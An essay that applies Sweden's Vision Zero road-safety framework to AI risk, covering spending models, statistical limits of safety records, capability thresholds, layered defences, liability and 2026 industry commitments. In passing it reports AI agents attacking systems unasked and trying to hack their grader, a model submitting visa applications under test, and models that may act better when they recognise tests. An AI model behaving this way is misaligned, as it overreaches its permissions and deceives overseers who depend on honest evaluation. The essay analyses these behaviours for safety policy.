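An optimist could credit the safety programme with the whole fall in deaths between 2000 and 2019, which Elvik and Høye put at 68.6%. A pessimist could look at deaths and serious injuries together, which fell by 54.1%, and count only the part due to lower speeds, better roads, and legislation and enforcement. Those factors make up 51% of the explained decline, which is itself 59% of the total, so the programme's effect was

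0.51 × 0.59 × 0.541 ≈ 16%.

The next step is to attach a price. Norway's record gives the effect of 19 years of work, while ξ is the effect of spending one year's GDP. Suppose it takes g years of GDP to reduce AI risk by the same proportion r that Norway achieved on its roads. Then

ξ = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/g).

The table gives the optimal yearly spending for several values of g, with everything else at Jones's baseline.

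| GDP needed to match Norway's reduction | Optimist (69%) | Pessimist (16%) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a year's GDP | 3.6% of GDP | 12.0% of GDP |
| One year's GDP | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Two years' GDP | 15.8% | 0 |
| Ten years' GDP | 0 | 0 |

If one year's GDP is enough to match Norway's reduction, optimal spending is almost seven times as high under the optimist's reading as under the pessimist's. In the top row, optimal spending is higher under the pessimist's reading, because safety is so cheap that the optimist removes nearly all the removable risk for a small sum, while the pessimist has to keep spending.

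The price of reducing AI risk matters at least as much as how we interpret the road safety record, and nobody can work it out from road statistics. Choosing the top row because Norway spent only a small part of its GDP on road safety assumes that a given share of GDP reduces AI risk about as easily as it reduces road deaths. The model was supposed to get that comparison from evidence.

### What a clean record can show

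Even a good guess at ξ would need checking against results, and roads and AI differ most in how well this can be done. The EU had 19,350 road deaths in 2025. With a count that large, the standard deviation from chance alone is about √19,350 ≈ 139 deaths, or 0.7%. For the difference between two years it is about 1%, so a fall of 2% or more is unlikely to be chance alone. The 3% fall in 2025 was therefore probably real, even allowing for crashes that kill several people at once.

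Finding the cause of a fall in road deaths is much harder. Bonander and colleagues had decades of data, covering hundreds of deaths a year, and still couldn't tell whether Vision Zero had roughly halved Sweden's road death rate or had no effect.

For AI catastrophes there is no count to work with, because none has happened. If the risk is p every year, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n. The highest yearly risk compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, comes from setting this to 5%:

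(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three, which applies to driverless cars that haven't yet killed anyone, also applies to AI catastrophes. At 95% confidence, ten years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above roughly 30% (26% without the approximation). Showing that the risk is below 1% a year would take about 300 years without one. Jones's baseline of 1% over a decade is about 0.1% a year, and confirming a risk that low would take about 3,000 years.

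A safe decade would also be almost no evidence that the spending had worked, because it would be almost as likely without the spending. In Jones's baseline, the chance of getting through the decade is 99% if society spends nothing and 99.33% if it spends 15.8% of GDP a year.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the risk stays constant. This is roughly true of Swedish roads from one year to the next, but AI systems in 2026 can do many things that those of 2023 could not. Years of safe experience with weaker systems are poor evidence about the safety of stronger ones. Also, anyone who checks the record will find no catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to check it after one.

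### Failures that road authorities can learn from

Road safety spending gets good returns partly because crashes are frequent, mostly independent of each other, and survivable for society as a whole. Engineers can study a crash, put up a barrier, and see within a few years whether fewer people die.

Suppose a country has 1,000 dangerous junctions, each with a 1% chance of a fatal crash in any year. It will have about 10 fatal crashes a year, and usually between 4 and 16. If a new design halves the risk, the authorities will notice fairly soon. Suppose instead that 1,000 copies of an AI model share a flaw, and that each year there is a 1% chance of something triggering it in all of them at once. The expected number of failures is still 10 a year, but most decades will have none, and when the flaw is triggered, all 1,000 copies will fail together. Developers could halve that risk and see no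 difference in their lifetimes.

Many ordinary AI failures are more like road crashes. When an AI agent deletes the wrong files or gives someone bad medical advice, the developer can count the cases, change something and count again. Developers could therefore measure what their spending on these harms buys, much as road authorities do. Those measurements are harder to apply to catastrophes. James Reason warned that in industry, the measures that prevent common small accidents may do little about rare large ones, and the same may be true of AI.

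### Estimates that exist for AI

Because there are no outcomes to count, forecasters have tried to estimate something easier than risk. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The delay is at least six weeks and is meant to give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects that include alignment.

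The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an estimate of what this would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group considers this estimate slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the six weeks' progress still happens.

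The group expects more from making companies wait before they use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. According to the forecasting model, keeping this up while AI was speeding up its own development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, though Lifland stresses that the figures for longer waits are very uncertain.

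These estimates are useful for comparing ways to slow AI down, and they suggest that a short pause in training slows it less than it appears to. But they come from a simulation of future progress, whereas Elvik and the other road researchers could check their models against deaths that had already happened. The estimates are also in days of delay, while Jones's model takes a reduction in risk, so converting them requires an assumption about how much risk a day of delay removes. If a year's delay removed a tenth of the risk, for example, 2.5 days would remove about 0.07% of it.

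Well-informed people disagree widely about that conversion. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. He thinks Amodei believes that the right choices within the United States could be enough. The delay estimate also leaves out what the 100 reassigned staff achieve, which could easily matter more than a delay of two or three days.

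## Applying a zero target and error-tolerant design to AI

Vision Zero combines several ideas, including a target of zero, indicators of progress, limits based on what people can survive, a rule about who must act, and design that tolerates mistakes. A government or AI company could adopt some of these without the others. How well each idea transfers to AI depends on the kind of harm. AI systems already cause some harms, such as false accusations of fraud, often enough to be counted. An AI catastrophe, meaning one that kills a large part of humanity, has never happened.

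Few researchers have compared Vision Zero with AI safety directly. The handbook by Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues has chapters on zero goals in workplaces, fire safety, suicide, disease and waste, but its closest chapter to AI is about automated vehicles. Two works in system safety, a field that looks for the causes of accidents in how people, organisations and machines interact, draw related parallels. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on Ralph Nader, the American campaigner who in 1965 attacked carmakers for blaming crashes on reckless drivers. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in software-controlled systems.

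In the table, parallels marked "published" appear in one or both of these works, at least in general terms. Those marked "new" are suggestions with no published source.

| Part of Vision Zero | For frequent AI harms | For an AI catastrophe | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of zero | Possible, once people agree what to count | The count is already zero | New |
| Indicators | Companies could measure many | No proven link to the outcome | New |
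| Injury risk curve | Possible for some tasks | None, so companies rely on judgement | New |
| Providers must act when users err | Common in practice, weak in law | Damage could exceed a company's assets | Published |
| Error-tolerant design | Works where people can undo the error | Works only if it contains the failure in time | Published |

### What a target of zero would count

Vision Zero aims for no deaths or lasting injuries, but accepts crashes that only damage cars. A similar target for AI already in use would be no deaths and no irreparable losses, but it would allow errors that people can notice and undo.

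The Dutch childcare benefits scandal would count as a failure under such a target. Dobbe describes how authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. A running count of false accusations could have revealed the problem early. In Dobbe's analysis, neither the software nor the organisation around it accounted for how a wrong classification would affect a family.

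It's harder to say who should do the counting. Road deaths have a standard definition, and the police attend the scene. An AI failure may leave no trace outside the company's own records, so the count depends largely on companies reporting themselves. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a White House task force told AI companies to report incidents. The task force's first action followed an incident at Anthropic in which a model under test submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks signatories to report a death within ten days of learning that their model was involved.

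Reported incidents will probably rise at first simply because companies start reporting them, much as better reporting raised Sweden's hospital count of serious injuries.

The number of catastrophes stays at zero until it is too late to prevent one, so a useful target would have to cover the conditions that make a catastrophe more or less likely.

### Interim targets and indicators

An interim target for frequent harms could look much like Sweden's. Suppose a company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, destroy data that someone needed in 200 of every million tasks. The company could promise to halve that rate in two years, a fall of about 29% a year. But if people give the agents three times as many tasks in that time, the number of cases rises by half even though the company has met its target. Vision Zero's targets are set as numbers of people harmed, so a faithful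 copy would need to limit the total number of cases as well as the rate.

Dobbe's account of system safety suggests using hazards as indicators. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to an accident when combined with worst-case conditions outside it. A fast road with no median barrier is a hazard even when nobody drifts into oncoming traffic. So is an AI agent that can erase a firm's only backup without asking anyone. A company could publish the share of its agents with that kind of permission, much as Trafikverket publishes the share of traffic on roads with a median barrier.

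Companies could also measure conditions that seem relevant to a catastrophe, such as how much of their models' internal activity they monitor, or how far a hired team of hackers gets towards stealing a model. But Sweden accepts an indicator only after researchers have shown that changes in it correlate with changes in deaths or serious injuries. Nobody can show this for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so an AI company could improve every indicator it tracks without reducing the risk of one.

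Near misses provide some evidence of the risk from AI. In the summer of 2026, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), concedes that nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but argues that more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over much of the internet's computers. That forecast may be wrong, but the incident showed that real AI agents can attack systems without being asked to.

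### Thresholds that accept some risk

AI developers manage severe risks mainly through capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, and companies promise to have stronger safeguards in place before releasing a model that crosses it. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Companies that sign the EU code commit to writing their own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and to going ahead only if their models meet them.

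Both approaches accept some risk openly, while Vision Zero never calls a death acceptable. In practice the difference is smaller, because road researchers who derive safe speeds tolerate a 10% risk of death or serious injury in each crash. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also says that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to exactly zero, only make them very small. A bigger difference is that AI companies largely choose their own thresholds, whereas Sweden's parliament chose the country's goal and public authorities set the speed limits.

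Companies also tend to describe the remaining risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the tests on its model Claude Mythos 5.1, raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company deserves credit for changing the rating in response to evidence, but readers can't tell whether the risk went from one in a million to one in 100,000 or from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Made-up numbers would be worse than honest words, but nobody can add up the risks without numbers.

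They can add up quickly. Suppose companies accept a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from each new model, and release 20 models a year between them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%.

The true figure would be lower if successive models share most of their risks, as versions of the same model probably do. Still, limiting the risk of each release doesn't limit the total risk. Anthropic alone released three versions of its top model between June and November 2026.

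### Why AI has no injury risk curve

Road authorities can set a speed limit using data on how people fared in crashes at known speeds. Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how different the equivalent decision is for AI. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

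Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, though it held this judgement "with some uncertainty". Two months later, it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict on 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

To replace this judgement with a curve, researchers would need a scale for how much help a model gives and data on how often people with that much help succeed. Controlled trials on harmless laboratory tasks, in which only some participants have a model's help, can provide some of this evidence. Such trials suit CB-1 better than CB-2, because the experts in the CB-2 definition are so rare that a trial could hardly recruit enough of them, and a harmless task may not resemble inventing a new weapon. There are also no real cases to check the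 results against, whereas Lubbe and colleagues could draw their curves from real crashes.

The human body tolerates about the same force in 2026 as it did in 1997, but Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in August 2026. The change may well have been an improvement, but it makes assessments from before and after August harder to compare. Swedish officials try to keep their indicators the same from year to year to avoid this problem.

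A threshold can be acceptable even if it is based only on judgement. Sweden's original speed limits weren't based on data either, and researchers later found that the 70 km/h limit for head-on crashes was probably too high. They could find this out because crashes kept happening, whereas the first clear evidence that a threshold for catastrophic AI risk is too lenient could be a catastrophe.

For ordinary mistakes, developers could draw something close to an injury risk curve by plotting the chance that an agent does irreparable damage against how long it works without a person checking. If each unchecked hour carries a 0.1% risk and the company tolerates 1% per task, someone must check the work about every ten hours. As with speed limits, developers can use data to work out the number of hours for each level of risk, but people have to choose which level to accept.

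### Who must act when users break the rules

Under the Swedish rule, road users must obey the law, but system providers must take further measures if people break it or get hurt anyway. If the same rule applied to AI, a person who tricked a model into helping with a cyberattack would still be guilty of the attack, but the developer would also have to find out why the trick worked and make the next attempt harder.

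Dobbe draws a similar rule from Leveson, who holds that operators' errors are a product of the environment they work in. His example is a Tesla on Autopilot that drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. Federal investigators found that both drivers had made errors, but also that Tesla's design had let the car's driver stop paying attention for long periods. Kroll and colleagues criticise AI developers on the same grounds, arguing that many safety practices push responsibility onto front-line staff and customers.

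The comparison with road safety is weaker for deliberate attackers. A speeding driver usually doesn't want to crash, whereas a terrorist wants to cause harm and will keep trying. Norway's version of Vision Zero clearly covers only normal, unintended errors. That would cover an employee who gives an AI agent the wrong instruction. Only the broader Swedish version, which includes people who reject the rules, would oblige a developer to guard against terrorists.

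Developers do much of this already, mostly by choice. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked them voluntarily and that no law would have protected the public if it hadn't. Sweden's road authorities are under little more legal obligation, since their duty is also mostly moral and political.

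The law can also make developers liable for harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't shield them. This is narrower than the Swedish rule, because a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing, while a Swedish road authority would still have to act after a crash in which nobody was careless.

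Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability alone isn't enough. It works reasonably well for frequent harms, because a company that keeps paying for the same mistake has a reason to fix it. But a catastrophe could cost more than the company owns, or leave nobody alive to sue. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected harm of $10 billion. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $500 million, a twentieth of the expected harm.

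### Designs that tolerate mistakes

Safe System engineers assume that drivers will sometimes drift out of their lanes, and design roads so that drifting doesn't kill them. Developers can likewise assume that models will make mistakes and that some users will misuse them. The simplest way to limit the harm is to make actions reversible. For example, developers can have an agent move old files to a store that keeps them for 30 days, and deny it permission to empty the store. The agent will still pick the wrong files sometimes, but the owner can get them back.

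Limited permissions can keep an AI agent's mistakes from becoming irreversible. For example, an agent may be allowed to draft a payment that only a person can send. A company can also release a model in stages. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the company launched one model in two forms in June 2026. Everyone could use Fable, which had filters that passed sensitive questions to a weaker model. Mythos had fewer restrictions and went first to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. By November, other organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

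These filters have drawbacks, as lower speed limits do. Anthropic tuned them cautiously at launch, so they sometimes caught harmless questions, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology. Whether the change was safe depends on how many of the removed blocks had been stopping anything dangerous, which can't be determined from the 85% figure.

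Defences outside the AI company can limit harm when a model fails, as crumple zones and ambulances do when a car crashes. If DNA synthesis companies screen their orders, someone who gets dangerous advice from a model will still struggle to obtain the material, though Gounder finds gaps in that screening. These defences also work against people who use another company's model or no AI at all.

Error tolerance is much less reliable for catastrophes, because nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads or a copy of a model once it is stolen. Anthropic's risk report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which is a sensible start. A design has to stop an irreversible failure before it leaves the company's control.

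### Why several layers may protect like two

Kroll and colleagues criticise two habits that make layered protection look better than it is. One is using the "Swiss cheese" model, which treats each layer as a slice with randomly placed holes, so that an accident happens only when the holes line up. The other is multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate parts. Both criticisms also apply to the Safe System's principle of layered protection.

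Suppose each layer of protection around an AI model fails to stop 10% of attacks, and 1% of attacks defeat every layer because they exploit a weakness that all the layers share. If the layers are otherwise independent, the share of attacks that gets through n layers is

0.01 + 0.99 × qⁿ,

where q = 0.0909 keeps each single layer's failure rate at 10%.

| Layers | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | With a shared weakness |
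|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

With the shared weakness, four layers do no better than two independent ones. A fifth layer would achieve almost nothing, so the money would be better spent on finding that weakness.

AI developers have reason to expect such weaknesses. Tests before release, monitoring and outside audits all depend partly on watching how a model behaves. If the model recognises tests and behaves better during them, several of these checks may mislead developers at once. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Unlike roads, attackers can also adapt to defeat safeguards, and AI models may be able to as well.

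Kroll and colleagues prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it. A roundabout, for example, removes the hazard of high-speed side impacts. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that never learned a dangerous skill, or an agent with no connection to the systems it could damage. Limiting an agent's access is easier than keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, because much of what helps someone design a pathogen also helps someone design a vaccine.

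### Learning from accidents or preventing the first one

Kroll and colleagues think AI safety work has mostly been wrongly focused on testing and improving models, because in past disasters the danger often lay in the organisation. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors already knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold. Constant time pressure, bad incentives and a dislike of bad news can keep such warnings from reaching anyone who will act. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety staff, room for habitual critics, and honest reviews after near misses. They insist that organisations can reduce risk but never "solve" safety.

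They also reject the existential-risk framing, in which AI itself is the potential disaster. They think it draws attention to hypothetical inventions and away from how harm arises in particular systems. Dobbe does not start from that rejection, but his examples, such as predictive policing and fraud detection, are also systems already in use.

The opposing argument is that system safety works only if people survive the accidents they learn from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that trial and error can't work for existential risks, because there is no opportunity to learn from errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in 2022 that developers must succeed on the first critical try. People who accept this argument generally want to stop or slow development until they have good evidence of safety. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group,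 published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.

Road safety results clearly support Kroll and colleagues on frequent harms, because Sweden made progress by treating each death as information about the road. The results give little support for setting catastrophes aside. Kroll and colleagues' own cases also count against doing so, since NASA's mistake was to discount a warning about something that hadn't yet happened. But their advice about organisations is useful whether or not they are right about catastrophes, because a company in a rush is more likely to miss the signs of both kinds of harm.

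If developers pause AI development to prevent a catastrophe, they need a way to decide when to resume. If they can learn nothing until a catastrophe happens, the pause will never produce the evidence needed to end it. Amodei argues that they can learn from weaker models. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too limited to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, but that current models show plenty of what can go wrong. Those lessons are useful only if stronger models fail in similar ways, and Anthropic's risk report warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

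### Amodei's delay

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model by at least six weeks falls between the two positions. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of alignment and security first.

This is a good sign by the standards of system safety, because a company under commercial pressure gave up time before an accident forced it to, which is roughly what NASA failed to do. But Amodei's stated aims are a better-behaved model and better protection against theft, and Kroll and colleagues would say that these cover only part of the system.

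Someone who thinks the first AI failure could be irrecoverable would find six weeks very short. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also proposes a legally required waiting period before companies use a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself.

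The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests another difference from roads, which is competition. An AI company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it has a reason to keep the wait short, while a road authority can lower a speed limit without losing traffic to a rival. That supports Amodei's case for a law that binds every company.

### The auditor commitments

The White House has so far relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu described part of the accord as "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan lists (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors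 to ‘monitor model safety’*).

By the end of 2026, each company is to have its own staff checking how safe its models are, an outside auditor under contract, and a published schedule for building technical safeguards. By the end of January 2027, it should have basic in-house standards for those safeguards, and it will try to have independent board members meet to check whether it is keeping its promises.

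These are interim targets of a sort, with dates that anyone can check. But they cover what companies set up, not how much harm AI does or how likely that harm is. In Sweden, the equivalent would be a promise to hire a road inspector, without a target for barriers or deaths. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

An audit could still help with frequent harms if the auditor can inspect a company's incident records and publish the totals. Kroll and colleagues are wary of audits that look only at the model, and group them with rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, with accreditation, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

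When the risk is a catastrophe, it matters more whether anyone can stop a release after a bad finding. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators employee-like access would help them find problems early, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But finding a problem doesn't oblige a company to act on it, and the December commitments are voluntary. Because of the order of the deadlines, an auditor who starts on 31 December may also have no minimum standard to check the company against for a month. After that, the only standard may be one that the company wrote itself.
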